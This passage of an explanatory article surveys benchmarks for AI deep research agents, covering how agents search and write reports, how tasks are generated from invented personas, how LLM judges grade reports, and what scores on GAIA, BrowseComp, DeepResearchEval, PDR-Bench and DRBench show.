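# Benchmarks for deep research agents: tasks built from personas, no-search baselines and what the scores show

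## What deep research agents do and how they are tested

A deep research agent is an AI system that searches and reads the web over many steps and then writes a report with citations. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to generate more. Software around the model lets it use a search engine and open pages. Google launched a product of this kind in late 2024 and OpenAI in February 2025, and Perplexity and xAI followed soon after (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, *Characterizing Deep Research*, 2025).

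People use these products for market analysis, policy briefs, legal work and household purchases that need research, such as cars and appliances. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), a run takes tens of minutes to do what would take a person many hours. Benchmarks are the usual way to test whether the reports are good enough to save people that time. A benchmark is a set of tasks that every system attempts under the same conditions, with one rule for scoring them all.

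### One run, from request to report

One everyday request in OpenAI's announcement is for a personalised report on the best commuter bike. A user might add that the ride is ten kilometres with one steep hill, that they have to carry the bike up three flights of stairs each night, and that their budget is €1,500.

The agent starts by planning, which *Deep Research*, a survey of the field by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes as breaking a complicated question into smaller ones. Some systems write all the smaller questions at once, and others write each one after seeing the last answer. For the bike, an agent can look up prices and weights at the same time, but it cannot check for recalls until it knows which models are on the shortlist. In ChatGPT, the user can now change the plan before work starts, restrict the search to chosen sites and interrupt a run, according to OpenAI's user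 guide, *Deep research* (2025), last revised in September 2026.

Then comes a loop, which researchers call ReAct. On each turn the model writes a thought, takes an action, and gets back an observation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, put it this way:

(τₜ, aₜ) ~ π(· | hₜ), where hₜ = (q, τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

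Here q is the user's question, τ a thought, a an action and o an observation. The history hₜ is everything before turn t, and π is the model, which produces the next thought and action from that history. The symbol ~ means that the model samples its output, so two runs on the same question can differ from the first turn.

In the bike run, the first thought might be that the stairs make weight the hardest constraint. The action is then a search for light commuter bikes with low gears, and the observation is a list of results. In the set-up that Liu and colleagues used, each search returned five results, each with an extract of at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The agent picks a promising result and, on the next turn, uses a second tool to fetch the full page. If the page shows that the bike costs €1,900, the agent might drop it and search again, adding price to the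 query. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) divides the actions of report-writing agents more finely, into planning, searching, reading, analysing and synthesising. Searching and reading bring in outside evidence, while the other three produce working notes for the agent's own use.

Every page the agent opens takes up space in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Shi and colleagues therefore list four main parts of a deep research system: planning, finding information, writing the answer and managing memory, which means storing and pruning interim findings. A run that goes well ends when the model stops calling tools and writes its answer. Other runs end because the context window overflows, a tool fails or the agent reaches a limit on turns or time. Liu and colleagues cut their agents off at 128 turns or 150 minutes. OpenAI said at launch that its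 own product would take 5 to 30 minutes.

The user then gets a report that recommends a bike or two, gives reasons and cites pages. Some of the report may come from what the model learned in training rather than from those pages. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, after the parameters, which are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. For example, a sentence saying that disc brakes stop better than rim brakes in the rain may well come from training. This is possible even if the sentence has a citation, since an agent can look up a source for something the model would have written anyway.

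### What a benchmark consists of

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, defines terms that fit most of the benchmarks in this field. A task is one test, with defined inputs and criteria for success. A trial is one attempt at a task. A grader is the logic that scores the attempt, and the transcript is the full record of what the agent did. The agent harness is the software that turns a model into an agent. The guide points out that a test of an agent evaluates the model and the harness together, which is easy to forget when reading a leaderboard.

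A benchmark also sets the agent's environment, meaning the tools it may use, the pages it can reach and the time it has. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks on industries and companies. Each task is a grid of eight entities, for instance eight Chinese carmakers, against eight questions, such as a firm's gross profit per vehicle, which gives 64 cells to fill. Every agent works in an isolated session with the same three tools, for searching, opening web pages and reading PDF files, and may make up to 200 tool calls in 30 minutes. The researchers switched off the search tools built into the commercial software so that differences in score would not simply reflect differences in search engines.

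A language model, GPT-5.5, grades each cell on a fixed scale. A cell earns 1 if the value and its derivation are within tolerance, 0.5 if the answer is partly right, 0.25 for a marginally relevant attempt and 0 otherwise. If no authoritative source discloses a figure, a justified "not available" earns 1 and a precise number earns 0. A task's score is the average of its cell scores, and the benchmark score is the average of the task scores.

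A language model used as a grader is called an LLM judge. Anthropic compares LLM judges with ordinary code and human experts. Code, such as a string-matching check, is fast, cheap and consistent, but it will fail a correct answer written in an unexpected form. Human experts are slow and expensive, and their judgment is the standard for the other graders. An LLM judge can grade free text at scale, but its verdicts vary from run to run and need calibrating against human ones. Which grader a benchmark can use depends mostly on what the agent has to submit.

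### Short answers and reports

Short answers are the easiest to grade. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), an early and much-used benchmark, has 466 questions written by people, each with one correct answer that is a number, a few words or a short list. For one of the easier questions, the agent must find the enrolment figure (90) for a clinical trial on a stomach bacterium in acne patients, which is listed on a US government website. For one of the hardest, it must start from a picture of two astronauts that NASA posted in January 2006 and find how many minutes a colleague of one of them spent in space.

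The questions are divided into three levels by how many steps and tools their writers needed to answer them. Level 1 takes at most one tool and about five steps, level 2 takes roughly five to ten steps and a mix of tools, and level 3 has no upper limit. A program grades each answer by standardizing its format and comparing it with the stored one, so no judge is needed. The researchers kept 300 of the answers private for a public leaderboard.

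BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, asks for the same kind of answer, but the answers are much harder to find. Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025) describe in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* how human "trainers" wrote its 1,266 questions by starting from the answers. A trainer chose a person, place or thing, picked a set of properties that together fit nothing else, and asked for the thing that has them all. One question asks for a short-lived television series of the 1990s, given only that one of its actors was born in Tennessee, another was a Caribbean immigrant, and a third had a father with more than thirty years in law enforcement. A proposed title can be checked against three biographies, but finding it may mean going through a great many series. The trainers also made sure that another person could not answer within ten minutes, and that the models of the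 time, including an early version of OpenAI's own deep research agent, failed.

Mialon and colleagues preferred answers like these because longer and more skilled output is harder for people to grade, and a model used as a grader may not be able to judge a model better than itself. But finding a name, as BrowseComp requires, doesn't test everything involved in giving the commuter advice. An agent can find the television series without weighing conflicting sources or deciding what to leave out.

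Report tests measure that part of the work, but they have no answer key. Two competent reports on the bike could recommend different models, because one might put the stairs first and choose the lightest frame while the other puts the hill first and accepts a heavier bike with a motor. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Simple QA to Deep Research*, attribute the difficulty to the openness of the task, which allows many valid research approaches and many good reports. Benchmark designers also have to set the scope carefully so that a task is neither unbounded nor reduced to a checklist. Anthropic adds that experts disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive, and that the correct facts change as pages are updated. For example, a price that is correct in March may be wrong by June.

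Graders of reports therefore mostly work from a rubric, a list of criteria, often with weights. Wang, Chen and colleagues give each criterion a set of yes-or-no checkpoints. The report's score is the sum of w × s over all criteria, where w is a criterion's weight and s is the fraction of its checkpoints that the report passes. A rubric for the bike report might put 0.5 on suitable models within budget, 0.3 on the trade-off between weight and gearing, and 0.2 on running costs. A report that passes half the checkpoints on the first, all on the second and none on the third scores 0.25 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.55. Although the calculation is exact, the weights and checkpoints reflect an opinion of what a good report contains, and in many benchmarks a language model chooses them.

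### How much searching makes it deep research

Deep research questions lacked a precise definition until Java and colleagues at Microsoft proposed one. Their definition depends on a body of documents, usually the whole web, and on an ideal human expert who does not already know the answer. A deep research question must have high search intensity, meaning that the expert has to process many units of information, each about a paragraph long. It must also have high reasoning intensity, meaning that finding, processing or combining those units takes non-trivial reasoning. They suggest typical thresholds of 20 units reached through at least 10 search queries, and more than ten minutes of the expert's time. They concede that both intensities are hard to specify precisely, so the thresholds are best read as conventions.

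In their examples, listing the papers that a large conference accepted in 2024 fails the reasoning condition, because the list has many entries but takes no thought. Finding the properties of a material in one given paper may need thought but hardly any search. Listing all Oscar-winning films that run between 80 and 95 minutes and are based on books by women meets both conditions, unless someone has already published that list. In that case one search is enough, and the same question no longer counts as deep research. The bike request would also stop qualifying if a magazine reviewed light commuter bikes for hilly cities at under €1,500.

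Java and colleagues do not consider a long report essential to deep research. They treat the answer as a list of claims, each supported by sub-claims, and set aside the writing-up as a separate problem because judging prose is subjective. That gives them something objective to score, but it ignores much of what a user sees. It is still unclear which benchmarks count as deep research. Java and colleagues include GAIA, although a level 1 question with five steps can hardly involve ten queries, while Xie and colleagues put it with the earliest and simplest tests of web browsing.

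### Where the tasks come from

Researchers hold three views on who or what should write the tasks. One is that a language model should invent personas, short descriptions of people with a role, an employer and a background, and then write the research tasks those people might set. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *DeepResearchEval*, saying that tasks written by experts are expensive, reflect the experts' own fields and are hard to keep up to date.

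Other researchers want experts and real users to supply the tasks, because they know what people in a profession need to find out and what a sound answer looks like. Domain experts built *DEEPWEB-BENCH*, including the derivation of each reference answer. A third view is that a task should start from facts that a grader can check. Java and colleagues, for instance, start with a scientific paper that reports the measured properties of a material. They give the agent the measurements, and it must name the material and find the paper. BrowseComp's trainers followed the same principle.

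The design of a benchmark affects what it can establish, and five questions are in dispute. The first is whether the tasks need retrieval. A model might write a passable report on industry trends from what it learned in training, and researchers can check this with a no-search baseline, the result a model gets without its search tools. The second is whether agents should work on the live web, which users have but which changes and may contain leaked answers, or on a fixed set of pages. The third is what the scores for reports measure, since a report can be clear, well organised and wrong. The fourth is whether automatic judges can be trusted to give those scores. The fifth is how much a user can infer about a single report from an agent's good average score.

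## Generating tasks from invented personas

One reason to have a language model write the tasks is that, according to Wang and colleagues in DeepResearchEval, expert-written tasks are expensive, narrow in range and hard to keep up to date.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) are mostly critical of model-made benchmarks in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, but they describe the same pressure. Models reach the top of a leaderboard within months of its release, and in some languages and fields a new human-written test may not be feasible. Requests from real users are authentic, but they are limited in number and in the fields they cover, according to *SearchArt* (2026), a paper on training search agents. A model can write a few hundred tasks on almost any subject for very little money, and can write different ones a month later.

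The weak point of this plan is variety. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), which compares large persona collections, notes that model-written data is known to suffer from diversity collapse, in which the model keeps producing much the same thing. Personas are meant to prevent this. If a model first invents a hospital pharmacist, a marathon runner and a manager of school meals, and then writes what each would want to find out, the three requests should differ. A persona used only to generate tasks, and never shown to the agent under test, is called a seed persona.

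### Persona Hub

The idea comes from work on synthetic training data. In June 2024, Ge, Chan and colleagues introduced Persona Hub, a collection of a billion personas drawn from web data, in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*. They argued that each persona brings out a different part of what a model knows, so a model asked to write a maths problem for each of a billion personas will produce far more varied problems than one given the same request a billion times. The Decoder's *Tencent researchers unleash an army of AI generated personas for data generation* describes their two methods of creating personas. In the first, a model reads a web text and derives a persona from it. In the second, it starts from an existing persona and invents related ones.

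The public release of Tencent AI Lab's *Persona Hub* (2024) was much smaller than the full collection. It has 200,000 personas and samples of what models wrote from them, including 50,000 maths problems and 50,000 instructions of the kind a user might give a chatbot. The lab warned that the data might contain inaccuracies and biases.

Later collections are designed to resemble real populations more closely. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion records with 1,290 attributes each. Its synthetic records come from statistical distributions based on outside sources, with rules about which attributes can occur together.

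DeepResearchEval applies the same principle on a smaller scale and without the sources. Its model is given the name of a domain and invents the people. The tasks also serve as a benchmark instead of training data. A request that nobody would make does little harm among millions of training examples, but in a benchmark of 100 tasks it accounts for one per cent of the result.

Few benchmarks for deep research agents generate their tasks automatically. Wang and colleagues compared eleven benchmarks and marked only three, including their own, as doing so. *DRACO* (2026), a competing benchmark, also classifies DRBench as synthetic, but Wang and colleagues don't, so it is not always clear which benchmarks belong in this group.

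### From ten domains to 200 candidates

Wang and colleagues adapted ten domains from an existing taxonomy: transportation, politics, finance and business, history, software development, industrial, sports and fitness, health, science and technology, and education and jobs. For each domain, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote five personas in a single response, for a total of 50.

Each persona has a name, a role, an affiliation, a subdomain and a background of 100 to 150 words on the person's education, career and interests. The personas can be students, hobbyists and employees as well as experts. Wang and colleagues gave the model four example subdomains in the prompt. Three are about artificial intelligence and the fourth is professional sport.

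GPT-5-mini then took one persona at a time and wrote four research requests for it, which gave 200 candidates. Each request had to require at least two rounds of web search from different perspectives and draw on several kinds of credible source, such as academic papers, news, policy documents, statistics and forums. It also had to be concrete, have a clear deliverable and be 10 to 50 words long. Experts were supposed to get strategic or analytical questions, and other people practical ones that still needed a lot of information.

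Further rules push the requests towards current affairs. Seven in ten should have an explicit time limit, such as "before 2025". Wang and colleagues also told the model to prefer hot topics, giving stablecoin rules, AI safety debates and semiconductor export bans as examples. They encouraged controversial viewpoints, comparisons between countries and predictions.

The prompt ends with four sample requests that follow its rules only loosely. In one, a parent whose son can't decide what to study or where to apply wants rankings, deadlines and application fees for the top universities in five broad subjects. At about 100 words, it is twice the limit. Another names three investors and asks what their philosophies are, without giving a date or specifying a deliverable. I think at least the parent's request would pass for a message from a real person, partly because it includes the worry behind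 the question.

### The qualification filter

GPT-5-mini wrote a note with each request on its main challenges and why it needed deep search. The same model then judged the 200 candidates, using each request, its note and the persona's background. It checked whether the request needs information beyond what was known before 2023, whether it requires comparing several sources and investigating from several angles, and whether its complexity suits the persona. It returned a yes or no and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues kept only tasks that scored above 0.7.

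This test is weaker than it seems, because the model reads its own argument for why the task is hard before judging whether it is. Most candidates also include a recent date because the earlier prompt called for one, and that largely meets the first criterion. The confidence score is the model's own estimate, so a score of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean that 70% of such tasks qualify.

A second filter removed tasks that a model could answer well without searching. Together, the two filters cut GPT-5-mini's 200 candidate tasks to 155.

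### One task on plant-based meat

One finished task in the health domain is a 28-word request to assess the leading plant-based meat products in the US and the EU as of 15 August 2025. The agent must cover nutritional quality, additives, sodium and whether the products count as "ultra-processed", and deliver comparative tables and public-health recommendations.

Wang and colleagues print the plant-based meat task without its persona, so the persona here is made up as an illustration. Suppose GPT-5-mini, given the word "Health", invented Elena Brandt, a nutrition adviser at a consumer organisation in Brussels. Her subdomain is food policy. In her background, she trained as a dietitian, worked in a hospital for six years and now compares packaged foods for the organisation's magazine. The model then writes four requests from this profile, including the plant-based meat task.

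The resulting task follows the rules by comparing two regions, fixing a date, including a disputed classification and asking for two deliverables. It also does well on all four of the filter's criteria. Manufacturers change their recipes, so old knowledge isn't enough. The sodium figures are on product labels, while the classification depends on scientific work such as NOVA, a system that sorts foods by how much they have been processed. The investigation has several parts, and a nutrition adviser could plausibly need it.

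But nothing in the 28 words shows that Elena is asking. In the earlier example, any good answer had to fit the commuter's stairs, hill and budget. Here an agent can't tell whether the tables are for shoppers, regulators or a manufacturer. The persona helped to choose the subject but didn't otherwise shape the task, which reads like a brief to a consultant. A real Elena might well have started with a shorter question, such as whether veggie burgers are any better for you than beef, and used the answer to work out what else to ask.

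### What seven experts approved

Wang and colleagues asked seven experts with PhDs to judge the 155 tasks independently against the same criteria for deep research: several rounds of search, evidence from several sources and substantial analysis.

| Experts approving (of 7) | Share of the 155 tasks |
| --- | --- |
| 0–1 | 0% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 6 | 30% |
| 7 | 9% |

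Wang and colleagues stress that 80% of the tasks were approved by at least four of the seven experts. That is a good result for a pipeline with no human writers, and every task got at least two votes. But only 9% of the tasks, or about 14, were approved by all seven. On average, an expert rejected roughly 30% of the tasks, even though two filters had already removed the worst.

Wang and colleagues then chose 100 of the 155 tasks by human ranking to reduce the cost of testing. If the ranking followed the votes, nearly all of the 100 had at least five approvals, since 65% of the 155 reached that mark. So the published benchmark is probably better than the 80% figure suggests. It is also less automatic, because people decided which third of the tasks to leave out.

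The experts saw only tasks that had passed the filters, so their votes show how often the filters let a poor task through, but not how many good ones the filters rejected. It is also unclear whether 80% is high, because there was no comparison group. It would be clearer if the seven experts had also judged 50 requests from real users, without knowing which requests were real.

The larger gap is that the experts did not judge whether a nutrition adviser in Brussels, or anyone else, would ask for a given task. They judged whether it was deep research. A task can need ten searches and four kinds of source even if nobody wants the answer, so the expert check doesn't test Wang and colleagues' claim that their tasks are realistic.

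### How alike invented people are

The 155 tasks come from only fifty personas, an average of about three tasks each, and five of those personas represent all of health. With so few, it matters a lot whether the personas the model invented are as different as they look.

*The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) reports on ten personas that GPT-4o wrote. They were aged 27 to 50 and strictly alternated between men and women. Each had a different job, but all the jobs were white-collar roles in technology, business and management, such as product manager and data analyst. Two experts mostly found the personas informative, believable and consistent, but they also found all ten stereotypical.

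In longer life stories, the sameness shows up in the style. *Synonymix* (2026) had a model write such stories and found that the facts differed but the structure and language were remarkably similar. A "fluorescent lamp" and a "kitchen floor" appeared in the stories of several unrelated people. The researchers also tried a sampling method that draws out less probable responses, but the resulting stories had the same stylistic features.

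Models also tend to invent some kinds of people more than others. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) had five models write personas to fit answers to personality questionnaires. All five favoured young, educated, white, heterosexual Westerners with centrist or progressive politics.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, looked at where the lean comes from. They used six open models to generate about a million personas of four types. The first type had only attributes sampled from US census data, such as age, sex, race and state. For the second, a model added measurable facts such as income and occupation. For the third, it also added tastes and political views. For the fourth, it wrote a free description starting from the census attributes. A model then answered survey questions as each persona would.

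The more of the persona a model had written, the further the answers drifted from those of real Americans. In a simulation of the 2024 presidential election with Llama 3.1 70B, personas built only from census data came closest to the real result, while those with freely written descriptions gave every state to the Democrats. The pattern held when Li and colleagues had each model vote on behalf of personas that the others had written, which suggests that the model casting the votes was not the cause. One model, Yi-34B, leaned to the right instead.

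The free descriptions were also more cheerful. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were common in them, and words about hardship were absent.

DeepResearchEval's personas are most like the fourth type, but are even less tied to a real population because they aren't built on census attributes. The required fields don't include age, country or income. A skew in the personas matters to a benchmark only if it changes the tasks. A dietitian of 30 and one of 60 could both ask about plant-based meat, which would give the agent the same work. The lack of hardship among the personas is more worrying, because people also need research when they are facing eviction, have a rare illness or owe money they can't pay. If a model rarely invents such people, it will rarely write their questions, and an agent could handle those questions badly without lowering its score much. This is an inference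 from how the personas read, and no study here has measured it for research tasks.

### How alike the requests are

*Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compares the variety of two sets of instructions that models wrote from Persona Hub personas with that of two sets that people wrote. One measure is the compression ratio, or how much smaller a text gets when a program compresses it. Repetitive text shrinks more, so a higher ratio means less variety. The human sets scored 2.47 and 2.58, and the persona sets scored 2.84 and 3.20. The persona sets were less varied on all five measures, including how often they repeated long strings of words.

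Kambhatla and colleagues also tested whether detail in a persona helps. They had models respond to creative-writing prompts with short personas, such as "a PR manager", and with detailed ones, such as a PR manager with a given set of interests. Personas made the responses of large models more varied, but short personas worked about as well as detailed ones. Responses from the two kinds of persona were also more alike when the prompts were longer. They concluded that detailed instructions override the persona.

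That is a bad sign for DeepResearchEval, which gives its model a background of up to 150 words followed by ten detailed rules that are the same for every persona. On this evidence, the role probably accounts for most of the variety among the tasks, and the rest of the background adds little. The comparison isn't exact, since Kambhatla and colleagues mainly measured variety in wording. A football coach and a railway engineer will still ask about different subjects, even if both want a comparative table as of August 2025. Spreading the personas over ten fixed domains guarantees at least some variety of subject.

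### What real users ask instead

An even spread doesn't match real demand, which is uneven. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook generated for a university chatbot with 322 that students said they had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' questions, such as "Timetable?", averaged 6.8.

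The three most common topics made up 59% of the students' questions and 37% of the generated ones. The academic calendar accounted for 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the generated ones. Thesis procedures came up five times as often in the generated questions as in the students'. No single page answered nearly half of the students' questions, because they depended on live data or personal circumstances, or were too vague. All the generated questions were answerable because the generator had started from the pages.

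These differences affected which system looked best. Kucia and Gawlik tested three ways of searching the university's pages and counted how often the right page was among the first five results. On the generated questions, a method that matched both meaning and exact keywords scored highest, at 90%. On the students' questions it scored 53%, while the same software without keyword matching scored 55% and was faster.

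*The Coverage Illusion* (2026) found something similar in a question-answering system already in use. Generated queries implied that over 90% of searches needed extra help from a language model, but the figure for real users was 27.8%.

Neither study used personas, and both looked at searches of a fixed collection, where people type a few words. People who expect to wait half an hour for a report may well write more, so the gap in length may not carry over to deep research. The gap in topics seems more likely to, because DeepResearchEval gives each domain the same number of personas regardless of how much research people do in it. An average over such tasks is a reasonable measure of breadth but a poor predictor of how well an agent will handle the requests it actually gets.

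Generated requests can be realistic, though. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) presents a pipeline that writes search queries for scientific papers. People compared 150 of these queries with others, without knowing the source of either. The pipeline's queries seemed about as realistic as human ones, and clearly more so than queries a model had written directly, which tended to be too specific and too formal. A similar blind comparison of research requests would directly test whether DeepResearchEval's tasks are realistic.

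### One model as writer and filter

GPT-5-mini wrote the personas, wrote the tasks and ran both filters. One worry is that a test might favour the model that made it. Xu and colleagues measured this effect with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model made a test, and the researchers compared its rank on that test with its average rank on the other two. A result of −0.6 means that a model ranked 0.6 places higher on its own test.

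The effect was large when the models wrote and graded texts in languages in which they perform poorly. For translation from Bemba, a language of Zambia, it was −0.59 for Gemini, −0.20 for GPT-4.1 and −0.62 for Claude. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that a model writing in such a language relies on a few patterns of its own, which it then handles better than other models do. For chatbot prompts in English, the effect was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, and −0.21 for GPT-4.1.

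DeepResearchEval is in English and a Google model gives the quality scores, so favouritism is probably a minor problem. There may still be some, because OpenAI's agent is one of the nine systems tested and the only model that still favoured itself in English was also OpenAI's.

A bigger concern is that the same model writes and filters the tasks, so both steps share its blind spots. If GPT-5-mini wrongly associates nutrition advisers with requests for public-health recommendations for two continents, it will write such a request and then approve it as suited to the persona. Using a different model as the filter would be an easy improvement, though models trained on much the same text may have the same blind spots.

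Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks, evidence and reports are limited to the English-speaking web, even when a task is about somewhere else. A thorough answer on plant-based meat in the EU, for example, would use labels and official advice in German, French, Polish and other languages, but the benchmark was not designed to test whether an agent can combine evidence across languages.

### Renewal

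Wang and colleagues answer doubts about the method by pointing to the expert check. They also say that the 100 tasks are only a sample, kept small because testing is expensive, and that the pipeline can keep producing new ones. They describe the result as a "live" benchmark, suitable for long-term monitoring.

Being able to renew the tasks is an advantage over a fixed set that experts wrote once. New tasks can ask about new events, and an agent can't have seen the answers to questions that didn't exist last month. But renewal still takes manual work, because somebody has to update the dates and hot topics given as examples in the prompt. Experts would also have to repeat the ranking that picked the best 100 tasks, or the new set would be somewhat worse than the old one.

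Generating more tasks doesn't necessarily produce more kinds of task. When Kucia and Gawlik drew random samples from their 1,851 generated questions, a sample of 165 covered 93% of the categories in the full set. The remaining questions mostly added more pages in the same categories, and the full set had none of the calendar questions that students wanted. Running DeepResearchEval's pipeline ten times would give 500 personas, but if what *Synonymix* and *The Impostor is Among Us* found about how models invent people holds here, many of them would closely resemble the first 50.

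Other researchers have tried to fix this by changing how the personas or tasks are generated. *Persona Generators* (2026) tries to cover the whole range of possible users, including unusual ones, because a model would otherwise produce mostly average ones. That should help with the missing people, but it doesn't show how common each kind of request is. *SearchArt* gives a model real requests as examples and has it write new ones with the same style and purpose. This requires collecting some real requests, which inventing personas was supposed to avoid, but a few requests are much easier to get than a few hundred finished tasks.

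## Testing whether a report suits a given reader

Agents tested on DeepResearchEval never see the personas used to create its tasks, so they can't tailor their reports to those personas. Other benchmarks give the agent a reader persona along with the task and judge how well the report suits that person.

The commuter who wanted a bike mentioned the stairs, the hill and the budget in the question. A test with a reader persona covers the case where the agent already has such information, from a profile or past conversations, and must work out which parts matter. Realism is more important for a reader persona than for a seed persona, which can be implausible and still lead to a sensible question. If the reader persona is implausible, the judge rewards reports for suiting someone unlikely to exist.

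### Who the readers are

*Towards Personalized Deep Research* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the fullest test of this kind, Personalized Deep Research Bench (PDR-Bench). Travel bloggers, financial advisers, education consultants and other specialists drafted 50 tasks, five in each of ten areas of daily life. Then 25 volunteers described themselves on a long form that asks about work, family, pets, diet, medical history, debts and tolerance for financial risk. Each volunteer chose tasks relevant to them, and a committee narrowed the choices to five people per task, which gave 250 task-person pairs.

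The other half of each profile is less authentic. Six annotators role-played the volunteers on a phone app, where they produced 5,939 items by saving posts, articles and purchase histories and chatting with the app's assistant. Each item had to be specific enough for someone to infer a trait of the volunteer from it. Most of what is on a real phone reveals much less about its owner, so agents can probably learn about the reader more easily here than in practice, even though the annotators added some noise.

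### One marathon plan for two people

In one PDR-Bench task, a runner with no experience wants to finish a first marathon in three months without injury. The runner has basic shoes and can train for about an hour on five days a week. Liang and colleagues show how the plan differs between two readers. One is a graduate student in clinical psychology who likes yoga and light jogging, works best in the early morning and depends on a scholarship. The other is a supply-chain manager with a wife, a daughter and an Alaskan Malamute. He hardly exercises, travels often for work, is mildly obese and has neck pain.

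The student's plan schedules runs in the morning, suggests a university running club and cheap equipment, and presents running as a mindfulness exercise. The manager's plan includes hotel-gym sessions for business trips, gradual weight loss, posture advice to protect his neck, and weekend runs with his family and dog.

The hotel sessions and the posture advice improve the report because they affect whether the manager can follow the plan and whether it hurts him. The details about the dog and mindfulness add little, though a judge who has the profile might reward them just as much. A good report for the manager would also tell him to see a doctor before starting. Both readers need to know that three months is short for anyone who has never run, and that one-hour sessions leave no room for the long runs that marathon training normally includes. Nothing in either profile would prompt an agent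 to mention these problems.

### How much a profile helps

PDR-Bench gives each report three scores out of 10. For personalisation (P), a language model reads the task and the persona and sets weights for four dimensions: how well the report serves the reader's goals, whether its content suits their knowledge and interests, whether its presentation suits them, and whether they can act on it. The model also writes weighted criteria under each dimension, and a second model scores the report on them:

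P = Σ w_d × (Σ w_c × s_c)

Here w_d is the weight of a dimension, w_c the weight of a criterion within it and s_c the report's score on that criterion. Quality (Q) is calculated the same way for depth, logic and clarity, but without considering the persona. For reliability (R), a model lists the factual claims in the report and checks them against the cited pages. R is 10 times the average of the share of cited claims that their sources support and the share of all claims that have a citation.

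To see what a profile adds, Liang and colleagues ran each system three times on 150 of the pairs: with the task alone, with the task and the phone data ("context"), and with the task and the volunteer's form. These are the personalisation scores for the six deep research agents:

| Agent | Task only | With context | With persona | Gain from persona |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OAgents (open) | 6.17 | 6.53 | 6.78 | 0.61 |
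| MiroFlow (open) | 5.82 | 6.07 | 6.65 | 0.83 |
| DeerFlow (open) | 5.11 | 5.02 | 5.38 | 0.27 |
| OpenAI o3 (commercial) | 5.13 | 5.48 | 5.46 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (commercial) | 4.57 | 4.70 | 5.12 | 0.55 |
| Perplexity (commercial) | 3.58 | 4.19 | 4.58 | 1.00 |

An explicit persona raised the scores of all ten systems tested, six agents and four ordinary models with a search tool, by about 0.6 points on average. Context raised the scores of eight, but DeerFlow and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search did slightly worse with it than with the task alone. Liang and colleagues conclude that more information consistently improves personalisation, but their results support this only for the explicit persona.

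Scores often vary more between agents than they change when a persona is added. OAgents scores 6.17 without a persona, which is higher than any commercial agent scores with the full persona. Much of the personalisation score must therefore reflect something else, probably how practical and well presented a report would seem to almost anyone. The gain from adding the persona is a better measure of how well an agent adapts, and Perplexity gains the most despite having the lowest score of the six. Small gaps are weak evidence in any case, because GPT-5, the judge, agreed with human evaluators about which of two reports was better in only 43% of comparisons.

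When Liang and colleagues average all three scores, OAgents, which some of them helped to build, scores 6.64, about level with Gemini's agent at 6.58. The average hides large differences between the two. OAgents is well ahead on personalisation, but only 38% of its cited claims had support in their sources, compared with 84% for Gemini. MiroFlow also fits its readers well, but gives citations for only about 4% of its claims. The marathon runner would therefore have to choose between a plan that suits his life and one with sources he can rely on.

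Liang and colleagues also tested three memory systems, programs that condense a user's history into something an agent can use. With Perplexity's agent on 50 of the pairs, O-Mem raised the personalisation score from 3.69 to 4.26, Memory OS raised it to 3.88 and Mem0 lowered it to 3.55. They compare these scores with 4.58 for an explicit persona and conclude that memory systems still fall well short. However, 4.58 is also Perplexity's score on the larger set of 150 pairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Some of the same researchers also developed O-Mem.

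### Facts planted in company files

A grader can count the facts in a report, but how well it suits a reader is a matter of opinion. *DRBench* (2025) has 100 tasks set in invented companies. Language models write a company profile and a persona, such as a regulatory affairs manager, and people correct both. A model then proposes research questions that suit the company and persona, and people choose and edit one. One question asks how a grocer called Lee's Market can use FSMA 204, a US food-safety regulation, to improve food safety and customer trust.

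Next, a model invents facts about the company that would help answer the question, adds irrelevant ones as distractors, and hides them all in emails, chats, spreadsheets and slides. The agent gets the question, the company profile and the persona, and has to find the relevant facts. Its insight recall is the share of those facts that it reports. To stop agents from copying whole files, the judge reads at most five more findings than there are relevant facts.

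The matching is strict. One planted fact is that 85% of Lee's Market transactions were linked to loyalty accounts as of the second quarter of 2024. An agent running on Llama 3.1 405B reported the 85% without the date and received no credit, while one running on GPT-5 included the date and received full credit.

OpenAI's deep research agent had the highest recall, but it found only 42% of the planted facts, even though it received the files directly and didn't have to search the company's software for them. Gemini's agent found 41% and Perplexity's 34%. All three scored between 87% and 93% for report quality, so a report can score well while missing more than half of the planted facts. The agents also avoided at least 96% of the distractors, but this is weak evidence of a good report, because an empty one would avoid all of them.

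DRBench uses a persona to shape the question and also shows it to the agent, so the persona is both a seed and a reader. The benchmark is a good test of whether a report is relevant to a company but a weak test of whether it suits a person, because the reader hardly affects the score. Consistency with the persona is one of six ratings that make up report quality, and the planted facts depend on the question. If the finance director of Lee's Market, rather than the regulatory affairs manager, asked about FSMA 204, the agent would have to find the same facts.

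### Comparing a report with the user's own writing

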